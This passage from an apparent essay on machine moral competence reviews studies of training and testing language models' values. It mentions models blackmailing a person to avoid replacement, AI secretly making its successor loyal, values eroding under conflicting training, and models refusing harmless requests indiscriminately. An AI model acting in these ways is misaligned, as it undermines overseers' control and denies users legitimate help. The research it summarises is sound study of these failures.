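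Li and colleagues, most of whom were at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, then turned to tests like the one with Kyle. They wrote a specification, a document describing how a model should behave. It explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents about this specification, and then on simple conversations that illustrated it. The average rate of misconduct fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other.

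The main rival method included the assistant's reasoning in the example conversations instead of using the documents. It reduced misconduct to 48 and 14 per cent in the two models. With many more conversations, it matched the documents' results in one of the models, so part of the advantage of the documents is that they reduce the number of example conversations needed.

The most useful experiment for the dispute about reasons compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second also explained the values behind each rule. The third divided the rules into many subrules without explaining the values behind them, and was as long as the second.

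Both the explanations and the subrules reduced misconduct, although the subrules should not have helped if understanding were all that mattered. The explanations worked better than the subrules against one failing, in which a model twists its safety rules to justify doing harm. In one model this happened in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. In the other, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

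This fits the common argument that someone who knows what a rule is for is harder to mislead about what it means. It also shows how well detailed instruction can do. Critics of transmission tend to compare reasons with bare commands, which are the weakest form of instruction. The main experiments of Kutasov and colleagues did not compare responses with reasons against detailed instruction.

### Values from the start

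Some researchers think that developers add values too late. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) suspected that a model learns bad behavior from the many stories and articles about dangerous AI in its pretraining text. To test this, they trained four medium-sized models from scratch on different selections of text, then asked each to act as an AI assistant and choose between two actions. One action was harmful but useful to the AI, such as secretly making its successor loyal to it.

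For some of the questions, Tice and colleagues had generated thousands of documents in which an AI faced a similar choice. They held back the other questions to test whether what a model learned from the documents would also affect its answers to those. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| Text used in pretraining | Questions with similar documents | Held-back questions |
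|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the text. All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on stories of good behaviour.

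These are large effects, and the held-back questions show that the model was not just repeating memorised answers. But the ordinary model was not far from guessing, since a model that guessed would choose the harmful action half the time. The test is also narrow, because the held-back questions came from the same question-writer, Claude Opus 4.5, and had the same two-choice format as the others. Choosing the better of two sentences is much easier than leaving Kyle alone when nobody has listed the options.

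Two of the results also suggest that what a model reads about doesn't fully determine how it behaves. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about AI behaving badly did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct a fault more easily if the model already has a clear representation of it. They also found that adding documents about AI behaving well only in the last tenth of the training before post-training brought most of the benefit.

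The result about timing fits poorly with a more ambitious proposal. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) calls for building in a commitment to values from the first token of training. Developers would rewrite the training text in the first person, present information as lived experience, add simulated social interactions and order the material sensibly. The aim is to tie values so closely to knowledge and skills that later training could not easily remove them. This is the closest anyone has come to Turing's idea of giving a machine an upbringing, but the proposal includes no experiments.

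If most of the benefit can come from the last tenth of training, it may not depend on starting early. Values learned early might still last longer under pressure. Tice and colleagues tested only ordinary post-training, so their results don't rule this out. The simulated quarrels are also interesting from Piaget's point of view, but Anna and Tom had to find a resolution themselves, whereas the text a model learns to predict already contains one.

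### How easily a lesson disappears

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well values taught through documents survive later training that conflicts with them, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They did not work for a company that sells models, and their results are the least encouraging.

One experiment used an invented port where an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews. A charter requires the clerk to assign runs to qualified crews in an order that favours those who have had less work. A clerk concerned only with profit would choose the cheapest crew. In midtraining, one model trained on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. It then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, so either motive would produce the right answer. In later assignments where the charter's choice was not the cheapest crew, the model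 followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2 per cent) with ones in which the clerk ignored the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. The model resembles Piaget's younger marble players, who believed that the rules were sacred but constantly broke them.

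Another experiment tested whether models could apply clauses for which they had no examples. This time the example assignments all followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. A large model that had never seen the charter documents got 19 per cent of the cases under the other two clauses right, compared with 53 per cent with the documents. In a smaller model, the improvement was only from 26 to 37 per cent. The benefit shrank further when the documents described these two clauses but no longer showed clerks applying them. General principles helped in cases without examples, but not very reliably.

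These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's report that the effects of its documents lasted through later training, but the two may be compatible. That later training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas in the invented port a few of the later examples pushed the other way. Baines and colleagues also cite mixed results from other work, including a study by OpenAI researchers in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after models were trained to reason.

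The port is a simple, artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once. They also point out that they copied published methods, and that companies may have better ones. It is also not obvious that a good learner should have ignored the 164 examples. If Jonas's teacher occasionally told a child off for walking past a fallen pot, Jonas would be right to conclude that the rule was wider than he had thought. The model may likewise have treated the few clear cases as the best evidence of what its trainers wanted. That inference would be sensible, but it is worrying in a system that is supposed to have values of its own.

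### Construction or better transmission

Most of these experiments are not cases of construction, because the models had already been given the ideas they later used. Anthropic's training text contained the reasons as well as the verdicts, and the advice to users stated the principles that the model later followed in its own dilemmas. The model made a real and impressive extension when it went from advising a user not to deceive an employer to not blackmailing Kyle. But both cases fall under a general principle against getting what you want by wrongful means, which the model had already encountered many times.

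The cheese experiment is closer to what Jonas did in the greenhouse. The examples fitted several rules and the documents made one of them more likely, so the model learned by inference, with some transmission to guide it.

Claude improved its own advice by drafting an answer, comparing it with the constitution, and rewriting the parts that fell short. Training then taught the model to reproduce the finished answer. People at Anthropic wrote the constitution, so the standard came from outside the model, although the revision looks a bit like equilibration and someone might see construction in it. The training step was like having a pupil copy out a corrected essay, which may teach her a lot even though she doesn't work out the corrections by copying them.

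Pretraining offers a better case for construction. When a model makes a wrong prediction, the training procedure adjusts it to predict better. Nobody specified how OLMo-2 should relate care to loyalty, yet it ended up with an arrangement of such ideas that no single sentence in its training data contained. A constructionist could fairly claim that the model had built this arrangement.

But in pretraining, a prediction counts as wrong only because it differs from what somebody wrote. If the text consistently excuses cruelty to slaves, pretraining will not correct a model that learns to excuse it too. Anna's idea of promising, by contrast, failed when Tom was angry, whatever her father had said about it. The arrangement in the model is therefore better described as a summary of how people already connect these ideas. This shows that transmission can produce organised knowledge as well as a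 list of verdicts, but the organisation largely follows the culture's own.

Boyd's point about prepared hearers helps explain why giving reasons works so well. Three million tokens of advice is tiny by pretraining standards, but it could have such a large effect because the model already had information about deceit, loyalty and blackmail, and only had to connect it with how an assistant should act. In Piaget's terms, this is assimilation. The result supports explaining things to learners who have enough background to follow, as Durkheim also recommended.

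To show that a model had constructed a moral idea, researchers would first have to make sure that the idea was not in its training text. This is difficult when the text includes much of the internet, but Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from their training text, so something similar might be possible for a narrow moral topic. Researchers could remove every passage in which one person releases another from a promise, then train the model on disputes about promises without telling it how to resolve them. If the model worked out that someone who has been promised something can release the person who promised it, that would be hard to explain as transmission.

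## Tests of moral competence in language models

A current language model would probably give a sensible answer, with sensible reasons, if asked whether Anna should have gone to the trampoline. But its training text contained so many arguments about promises that the answer is weak evidence of anything more than moral performance. In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues explained why better evidence is hard to get and how researchers might get it.

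### Three obstacles to a fair test

One obstacle is that a model may only be imitating moral reasoning (the facsimile problem). Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial tests, with cases in which an imitator is likely to make a mistake. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* retells one, about a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The donation sounds like incest because the baby will be the son's genetic half-sibling, but the usual objections to incest don't apply. A model that condemns the donation as incest is probably reacting to the words. Once such a case is published, later models may train on it, which would spoil it as a test.

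Another obstacle is that one decision can involve many considerations. Someone choosing a dish in a restaurant may think about animals, price, health, family custom and whether she is sharing it. A model could make a reasonable choice by considering only one of these. Haas and colleagues propose changing one detail at a time to see whether the model's judgement changes when it should. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a university where one of them teaches, gives the example of lying to one's spouse. The lie becomes acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Such tests can help confirm competence as well as expose imitation, because a model passes only if it responds to the right details and ignores the rest.

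Testers also have to vary how they ask a question. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to pick an option or write a short reply. A tester who used only one format could easily have mistaken the answer for a moral view.

The third obstacle is reasonable disagreement. When thoughtful people and whole cultures differ, nobody can mark a model against a single answer key. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. That would help, but a model that gives each culture the answers it prefers may only be telling people what they want to hear. Testers would also need to check whether the model can recognise when a local custom is cruel.

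The philosopher Joshua May, who reviewed Nichols's book and co-wrote the *Nature* article, told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems are morally competent. The article's argument supports the weaker claim that the usual tests could not show competence even if a model had it.

Asking people which answers they prefer doesn't reliably test a model's moral competence. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications written by humans or by language models. They had no overall preference for the human ones, and preferred the models' in especially hard moral cases. But they agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, and typos and length also affected their ratings.

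### Kohlberg's stages, scored by machine

Researchers first gave language models moral tests designed for people. MINT Lab's literature digest *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that in a 2024 study GPT-4 scored about as high as graduate students on the Defining Issues Test. That result is now dated, and the test is poorly suited to models because test-takers only rate and rank considerations supplied to them.

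*Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* describes giving Lind's Moral Competence Test to ChatGPT. The test is hard for people because they want their own side to win. A model with no attachment to either side could rate the arguments evenly without overcoming that bias, so a high C-score would mean less for a model than for Paul.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, returned to open answers. They gave 13 models six dilemmas: Heinz, the runaway trolley, a lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They used three prompts for each dilemma, one plain, one asking the model to reason step by step and one asking it to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected more than 600 answers and had another language model assign each one to a stage.

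| Stage | Models' answers | Human figures used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Eighty-six per cent of the answers were at stages 5 and 6, which few people reach. Even the smallest model averaged 5.17. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 on the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 on the trolley dilemma, and the three ways of asking made no statistically significant difference. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think the models learned in post-training to talk like mature moral reasoners without developing into them.

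The models certainly talk about universal principles, but much of the rest is doubtful, starting with the scoring. No human scorer checked the stages. Kasat and colleagues compared three judge models and found similar average scores, but judges can have similar averages and still disagree about individual answers. The judges had also been through similar post-training to the models they scored, so they may share a bias toward talk of universal principles. The scoring also put nearly a third of the answers at stage 6, which Kohlberg had dropped from his own scoring manual.

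The dilemmas are no better at revealing a model's own thinking, because the Heinz dilemma has been a textbook example for decades, often with a sample answer for every stage. The human figures are round numbers, and one source that Kasat and colleagues name for them is the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people about dilemmas for self-driving cars and did not measure stages. Stage 5 is rare in people, so the direction of the contrast is probably right, but its size is unknown.

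Some of the paper's numbers also contradict each other. It measures how far each model's mix of stages is from the human mix, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). One chart gives a range of 0.20 to 0.76, but another puts every model above 0.60. A model that answered only at stages 5 and 6 would score at least 0.61 against the human figures in the table, so 0.20 makes no sense for models that supposedly answer almost entirely at those stages. The table also puts 10 per cent of answers at stage 4, but a chart shows only two models giving stage 4 answers, at about 11 per cent of their answers, which would be less than 2 per cent of the total.

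Even if the numbers were perfect, Kasat and colleagues would have weak grounds for saying that a system whose stage never changes is not reasoning about the particular problem. On Kohlberg's theory, people should keep to one stage too, and two answers at stage 5 can have quite different content. The models' decisions did depend on the dilemma. Nearly all of the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases, and nearly all followed it in the doctor's case.

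The researchers did not measure the mismatch between reasons and choices convincingly, which makes it less damaging. They treated breaking a rule as the principled choice that high-stage reasons should lead to, but Kohlberg's method assumes that people can defend either choice at any stage. For example, a model's answer that the doctor should tell the truth because patients have a right to know supports following a rule for a stage 5 reason, so the reason and the choice are consistent.

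The researchers also could not tell whether moral competence developed, because they compared finished models of different sizes. To look for development, they would need copies of one model saved during training, like those Reblitz-Richardson used. They hoped a model specialised for programming would serve as a control, since it had presumably received less moral training. They say it reached lower stages, but in their table it averages 5.33, above six of the other twelve models.

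With this method, a model can be scored at a high stage for using the right vocabulary. High stages are therefore evidence of performance, and the study doesn't show whether the models also have moral competence.

A 2025 study summarised by MINT Lab provides better evidence that models' stated reasons can mislead. It put 640 variations of the trolley problem to more than 50 models. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. At least some of those explanations must have left out what the models had considered beforehand. If Haidt is right, people do this too, so these omissions don't prove that models lack moral competence. They do mean that testers can't take a model's explanation at face value.

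### Finding what matters in the first place

In most test dilemmas, models do not have to identify which facts matter, because the writer has already chosen the relevant ones and left out nearly everything else.

Kilov and colleagues compared six models with ordinary people and philosophers on only twelve cases. The models and people all identified the relevant facts, attached reasons to them and argued for a conclusion. Human judges then picked the better of two answers without knowing their source. On standard vignettes, the models generally did better than the ordinary people, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five abilities tested.

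The researchers then wrote new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided loaded words such as "betrayed". On these cases, several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to pick out what mattered fell sharply. This comparison is better evidence about competence than any stage score, since the two experiments differ mainly in how far the writer has already selected and labelled the morally relevant facts. It also suggests that earlier tests overstated the models' competence by doing this for them.

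The result may already be out of date. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (Seth Lazar, 2026) describes a larger follow-up by the same group, who generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000, ranging from family life to public affairs. They asked newer models to list the morally relevant facts in each case, then asked again after adding distractions such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat. The two lists largely matched, though the distractions severely disrupted one tiny model.

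But matching lists show only that the distractions didn't change what the model listed. A model that missed the cleaner's skipped lunch break both times would still produce matching lists. Lazar admits that the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones. He also makes the more basic point that anyone who has reduced a real situation to 500 words has already picked out most of what matters. His group has begun testing models on video, using 190 hand-labelled clips, but it has no human results for comparison, and he makes no firm claims about how well the models do.

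### Marking the reasoning instead of the verdict

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on testing models' moral abilities, published between 2020 and 2025. They found that the field concentrates on whether models reach the same verdicts as people. A model can match a verdict for a bad reason, so checking for a match tests performance rather than competence. It can be a poor test even of performance in real dilemmas, where there may be no agreed verdict to match.

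Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to score the reasoning itself in *MoReBench*. Philosophers wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what a good analysis should include or avoid, covering 1,000 cases. In a case about a doctor and a frightened patient, one criterion might be that the answer considers what the patient has asked to know. Two models could earn the same score for opposite conclusions, which partly addresses the problem of reasonable disagreement.

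According to MINT Lab, models met 77.5 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those on logical reasoning. The models therefore appear to perform well on the basis of poor reasoning. The best models scored roughly 60 to 70 per cent overall, which seemed to confirm that models still needed to improve considerably.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which Lazar co-wrote with Menghang Zhu, disputes this reading. The philosophers had written the criteria and the models had written the analyses, so nobody knew how a philosopher would have scored. The researchers therefore had models write criteria too, and these scored as high as 89 per cent when marked by the original method. The models' analyses also scored higher once the researchers removed ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria.

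This is a convincing reason not to treat 60 per cent as a failing grade. It is less convincing as proof that models reason as well as experts, since a model asked for a thorough checklist will cover more of someone else's. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* also proposes that future tests use criteria written by models under human supervision. That could be efficient, but the criteria might reward whatever models already tend to say. The paper concludes that models can identify and weigh moral considerations in structured dilemmas, but leaves open whether their judgements rest on the right sort of reasons.

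### Judgements that fit together

A model can produce a decent argument for almost any single verdict, so comparing several of its verdicts is more revealing. Lazar describes an experiment that does this. Researchers write seven versions of a statement such as "a charity saves ten people", each with more people saved than the last. They then ask a model to choose between each version and some unrelated good thing, twenty times. If the model's preferences are coherent, it should not choose the charity less often as the number of people saved rises.

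When asked directly, the models ranked the versions as expected about 97 per cent of the time. When they had to make choices, the best models scored only 70 to 80 per cent for keeping to that order, compared with 10 per cent for a model with only pretraining. Post-training evidently improves coherence a great deal. But if a model ranks saving more people as better and doesn't reliably choose accordingly, its judgements are not fully connected. The choices were artificial, as Lazar says, so the results are evidence of how well a model's values fit together but don't predict what it will do.

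Lazar and two colleagues also tested whether models can tell which rules deserve obedience. They collected the kinds of request people post on internet forums for help getting round rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to do so. In these cases, helping would hurt nobody. They added control cases in which a model would be right to refuse.

OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether the rule was good or bad. xAI's Grok was equally indiscriminate in helping, even with many of the harmful requests. Claude and Google's Gemini were better at distinguishing good rules from bad ones, though all the models deferred to bad rules more than Lazar thinks they should.

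This comes close to the tests Haas and colleagues want, which change one detail at a time, and it bears on Piaget's contrast between heteronomy and autonomy. A model that refuses to help people get around both good rules and absurd ones is treating "it's a rule" as reason enough. It may still be able to tell them apart. Lazar blames post-training, and a company may prefer a model that errs on the side of obedience. The model would then be failing to act on its judgement, and acting on judgement is also part of moral competence.

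### Doing as well as judging

Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is acting on them. He is confident that the best models have analytical competence for individual cases, and this fits the recent results on short texts. He also sees no fundamental obstacle to their acquiring practical competence, but this is mostly a prediction.

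The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, which tested models on 100 everyday requests that raised ethical problems, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 per cent of the requests that would break a duty, while Grok 4.2 carried out many that other models refused. The GPT-5 models had the lowest rate of clear mistakes, 12.8 per cent, although they mostly avoided moral language. Good performance therefore doesn't require the lofty vocabulary that Kasat and colleagues worried about.

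The benchmark is less informative about competence. Three models from the same companies as most of the models tested judged the answers by majority vote. Refusing to break a duty also isn't always right, so a low compliance rate mainly reflects the outlook a company has trained into its model. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decisions most when instructed to favour duties or outcomes. This looks more like obedience than openness to reasons, since the instruction supplied the outlook.

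*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to testing conduct by measuring whether models in a game will accept a loss to avoid killing animals. Some ran over animals even when sparing them required no sacrifice, and models set to think harder were no more merciful. The test is still a game, and a model may treat its animals as scenery. But if these models would also explain why needless killing is wrong, their explanations would be poor evidence of how they act.

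Stage scores, matching verdicts and people's approval measure performance, and a model could do well on all three by learning what a good answer sounds like. The results that bear most on competence therefore come from the tests with buried facts, good and bad rules, and rising numbers of people saved, in which researchers changed the morally relevant details and checked whether the model responded correctly. These results suggest that the best models can recognise moral considerations in short texts very well, but connect their judgements and act on them less reliably. MoReBench adds evidence that models can recognise moral considerations, provided its percentages are not read as grades.

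## Whether a system without a childhood could be morally competent

Even if a language model passed every moral test in use, a constructionist might deny that it was morally competent because of how it had learned to pass them. The argument would go like this:

1. Moral competence requires grasping moral reasons as reasons, and not just producing the answers they support.
2. A learner can come to grasp them only by reorganising her own thinking in conflicts with other people in which she has something at stake.
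3. Artificial systems go through nothing of the kind.
4. Artificial systems therefore lack moral competence.

The first premise is close to a definition, since moral competence means judging and acting well for moral reasons. The second could describe how human beings come to grasp moral reasons, or it could set a condition that anything must meet to count as grasping them.

The second premise is doubtful as a claim about human beings, because Blatt's pupils advanced by discussing strangers' dilemmas in which they had nothing at stake. Even if it were true of humans, it would not settle whether a machine could be morally competent. For most of history, people could become immune to measles only by catching it, but having been ill was never part of the immunity itself, and a vaccine now produces immunity without the illness. The premise rules out machines only if it describes what a system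 needs in order to have moral competence at all, and not just how humans acquire it.

### A copy made by lightning

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that helps test whether a system without a childhood could be morally competent. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write his articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

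Suppose the same thing happens to Anna when she is thirty. Her copy seems to remember the den and the trampoline. When a colleague invites the copy out on an evening she has promised to a friend, she explains that the friend has kept the evening free for her. The copy would pass any test that Anna would pass, including tests nobody has invented yet. But she has never quarrelled with anyone, so if she is as morally competent as Anna, competence does not require a past.

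The copy's missing past affects which obligations she has, but not whether she can understand obligations. Anna may have promised to visit Tom next week, for example, while the copy has made him no promise. When the copy makes her first promise, she seems to understand it as well as Anna would have.

Davidson would have disagreed. In a passage Millikan (2014) quotes in *On Swampkinds*, he says that Swampman can't recognise his friends because he has never met them. Davidson also did not see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he makes, or have any thoughts. On this view, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's past dealings with the world, so the copy has no thoughts about promises and grasps no reasons for keeping them. Theories that explain the content of thoughts through evolution and learning lead to a similar conclusion. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports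 that, in an informal survey of the author's colleagues, this conclusion was the main thing that put them off such theories.

Davidson's later work gives people who think history matters a better reply. He argued that a creature can have thoughts only if it has interacted with another creature while both were responding to the same things. Otherwise, it could not distinguish being right from seeming right. One could extend this to morality by arguing that Anna's belief that she let Tom down can be correct or mistaken partly because Tom can contradict her, and that someone whom nobody has ever contradicted would only appear to have such a belief. On this view, history is part of what it is to grasp a reason, so it is no objection that the copy behaves just like Anna.

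But it still supports much less than the second premise. It requires dealings with other people, but it doesn't require a childhood, anything at stake, or a change from one way of thinking to another. Anna's copy could presumably meet the requirement after a few weeks of ordinary conversation. Perhaps a machine could too, if people corrected it about things that both they and the machine could examine.

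### Values implanted overnight

Alfred Mele gives a different reason for thinking that history matters. In one of his cases (Mele 2025, in *Moral Responsibility*), an exceptionally nice woman has worked hard to become that way. Overnight and without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Many people feel that she is not responsible for what she does, even though it is what she now wants to do. If they are right, whether someone is responsible for acting on her values may depend on how she got them.

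The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt disagreed, holding that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well enough with the rest of her mind, it makes no difference how she came to have it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) challenges this with a milder case. After someone manipulates Beth, she wants to study and is glad to want it, yet she does not seem responsible. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* sides with Frankfurt, arguing that the way people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their responsibility. We may also be reluctant to blame the nice woman for another reason. Mele notes that some readers worry that such a thorough change replaces her with another person, in which case we would be declining to blame her for what somebody else did.

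These cases are about responsibility, which differs from competence. Suppose the manipulators work in the other direction, and a ruthless man wakes up with a kind woman's values and understanding. On his way to work he notices that his elderly neighbour hasn't taken in her milk, and he knocks to see if she is all right. He may deserve no credit for becoming kind, but he can now notice what matters, explain it and act on it. Children do not choose their upbringing either. Ruth's parents decided that she should learn to care for a rabbit, but people still regard her concern for it as her own.

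Mele's own conclusion would not exclude machines even from responsibility. He defends a negative requirement about a person's history, roughly that nobody suddenly replaced values she was responsible for with radically different ones. A newly trained system seems to meet this requirement, because there was no earlier person whose values the developers erased.

A positive requirement would say that an agent must have a past of its own. Mele does not go that far, because a being like Athena may be possible. She is created by magic with a full set of beliefs and values, any of which she can discard. If she is possible, he thinks, she could be responsible for the first thing she does. He also describes Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. The next day Phil helps to build a house for charity,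 as he often does, and Mele doubts that most readers would deny him credit just because the new belief did not come from his own experience.

Mele's "minuteling" is probably the case most like a language model. Scientists keep a cloned human body unconscious for years, then give it a copy of a real person's entire psychology, including apparent memories. It wakes, makes one morally important decision, and dies within a minute. Mele is undecided about whether it is responsible for that decision. But he points out that even if Davidson is right about Swampman, a minuteling can have beliefs and values, because it got them from someone who had them. A language model's information about promises also comes from people who made and broke them, though through their writing rather than a copy of anyone's mind. So the lack of a childhood may not matter if the system has inherited enough from people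 who had one.

### Error, equals and stakes

The third premise is too strong. Training reorganises a network in response to error, and probes suggest that models develop an organised representation of moral ideas during pretraining. A constructionist has to explain why this is the wrong kind of reorganisation.

She could start with the source of the error, since pretraining corrects a model only towards what somebody wrote. Tom's anger is better evidence, though he might be angry about something that wasn't Anna's fault. Anna can ask him why he is upset and decide that his complaint is unfair. Ordinary training has no such step and adjusts the model towards the target whether or not the target is any good. This seems the most important difference, because judging complaints is much of what a morally competent person does. Developers could reduce this difference by having a model assess an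 objection before they train it to comply.

A model also has no equals to learn from. Its developers can rewrite it, which makes the relationship even more one-sided than the one between parent and child that Piaget distrusted. But the evidence that people need equals is weak, since students learned more from partners slightly ahead of them, and children learned more from parents who asked good questions. It seems to matter more that learners can answer back and that their answers can change something.

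Finally, Anna had something at stake, because she could have lost a friend. In training, "reward" is a number that determines how the procedure adjusts the model, and nobody has shown that a model minds a low one. The evidence from children is mixed on whether stakes matter. Blatt's method worked to some extent without them, but in Walker and Taylor's study, family talk about the child's own dilemma was the better predictor of progress. Having something to lose may matter more for caring about a reason than for understanding it. If so, a system without stakes might judge well but act unreliably when acting well interferes with its task.

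The third premise is therefore true if it means that models do not have conflicts like Anna's. But then the second premise must mean that every feature of those conflicts is necessary, and researchers have not shown that even for children.

### Feeling, exploring and sharing a way of life

Véliz (2021), another critic of machine morality, argues in *Moral zombies* that the obstacle is the lack of sentience rather than the missing childhood. She defines sentience as at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A moral zombie would behave exactly like a human being but feel nothing. If a woman asks it to get off her foot because it is hurting her, it moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, because it has no idea what hurting is. She thinks that a being that feels nothing can have "values" only as items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights, and so cannot act for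 moral reasons.

On this view, Anna's copy could be morally competent from the start if she can feel, but a robot that felt nothing could not be, even after ten years in playgrounds. Véliz does not require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because she knows what other pains are like.

Véliz's argument is stronger about caring than about judging. A doctor born with the rare condition of feeling no physical pain could still learn what hurts her patients and treat them considerately. Véliz could rightly answer that the doctor knows fear and grief, but that leaves us without a human example of someone who feels nothing at all. Psychopaths feel pain, yet they are largely unmoved by other people's. Véliz replies that sentience is necessary but not sufficient, and cites research in which psychopaths who tolerated more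 pain also tended to be more callous.

Some of what she says about algorithms is out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it, but people now often change a language model's answer by giving it reasons. She could say that this only looks like persuasion, but then her case depends entirely on the claim that the model feels nothing. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. She also worries that calling machines moral agents will let the people who build them escape blame. That worry is sensible, but it isn't evidence about whether machines are morally competent, and an employer can be liable for an employee's mistakes even when the employee is competent.

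The American psychologist Alison Gopnik describes children as experimenters who learn by acting on the world and watching what happens. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) illustrates the limits of AI with three stories, including the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers promise to make soup from a stone and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. She had earlier used the tale to argue that the intelligence people see in language models comes largely from the people who wrote their training text and rated their answers.

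Children experiment on people as well. In a 1997 study by Betty Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed that she loved raw broccoli and disliked crackers, then held out her hand for some food. Fourteen-month-olds mostly gave her crackers, which they liked themselves, while eighteen-month-olds gave her broccoli. Gopnik and two colleagues later suggested that two-year-olds who reach for a forbidden lamp while watching their mother's face are testing how her wishes differ from theirs.

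This is a better account of what a text-trained model lacks than simply saying it had no childhood. Leah can push Omar's swing a little higher to see if he still likes it, while a text includes only the pushes that somebody thought worth describing. But the obstacle is practical, since developers can let systems act and observe the results, and some already do when they train models to use tools. An agent that experimented on people's feelings might learn a good deal about morality, though it could hurt people if it were built carelessly. Exploration also doesn't ensure concern for others, since a bully may be very good at finding out what upsets people.

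In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) starts from the skill of recognising what matters in a situation. Following McDowell and other modern Aristotelians, Graff thinks no finite set of rules can replace this skill. Suppose a care robot reminds an old man to take his medicine and he refuses. Whether it should tell his family depends on how clear his mind is, how dangerous a missed dose would be, and whether the family is caring or overbearing, which can show in anything from their tone of voice to how often they visit.

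A network that learns from examples avoids rigid rules but may draw the wrong lesson from them. Graff imagines a robot that learns to stop a patient on a gluten-free diet from buying bread. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, the robot stops him from buying that too, because it has learned to recognize bread without learning what the diet is for. People usually avoid such mistakes, Graff argues, because teacher and learner share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. They have similar bodies and reactions, and a learner can understand a raised eyebrow or the question "How would you feel?"

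Graff's robot learns from labels such as "this act is wrong", and this part of the paper describes older technology. A current language model would have no trouble with gluten-free bread, and developers can train it on explanations as well as verdicts. But another part of the argument has become stronger, because a model that has read millions of conversations can respond to correction with "I see your point" whether or not anything else has changed. A friend who says the same words in a certain tone gives some evidence of having understood.

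Graff admits that such a system might do the right thing at least as well as good people do, but objects that we could not reliably know this in advance. This objection supports caution and better tests, but it does not show that the system would lack moral competence. Researchers can also look beyond good manners and past results. They can vary the details of a case, and they can partly examine what happens inside a network, which nobody can do with a friend.

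### Settling for less than moral agency

Some philosophers accept that machines are not moral agents and ask what they could still do. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, proposes that AI systems could follow Kant's rule of acting only on maxims that everyone could act on. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "I will keep my promises." Critics object that this rule can test a maxim but can't determine which facts to include in it. Jonathan Dancy, for example, points out that causing pain is generally wrong, but may not be when it is a legal punishment, and is wrong again when the person punished is innocent.

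Sanwoolu answers with recent work on what Kant called judgement, the ability to connect general rules with particular cases. Suppose a woman has promised Toby $5,000. She starts from the maxim that she ought to keep her promises, then considers that she made this one under duress. She revises the maxim to say that people may break promises made under duress. She then asks whether everyone could act on the revised maxim and finds that they could.

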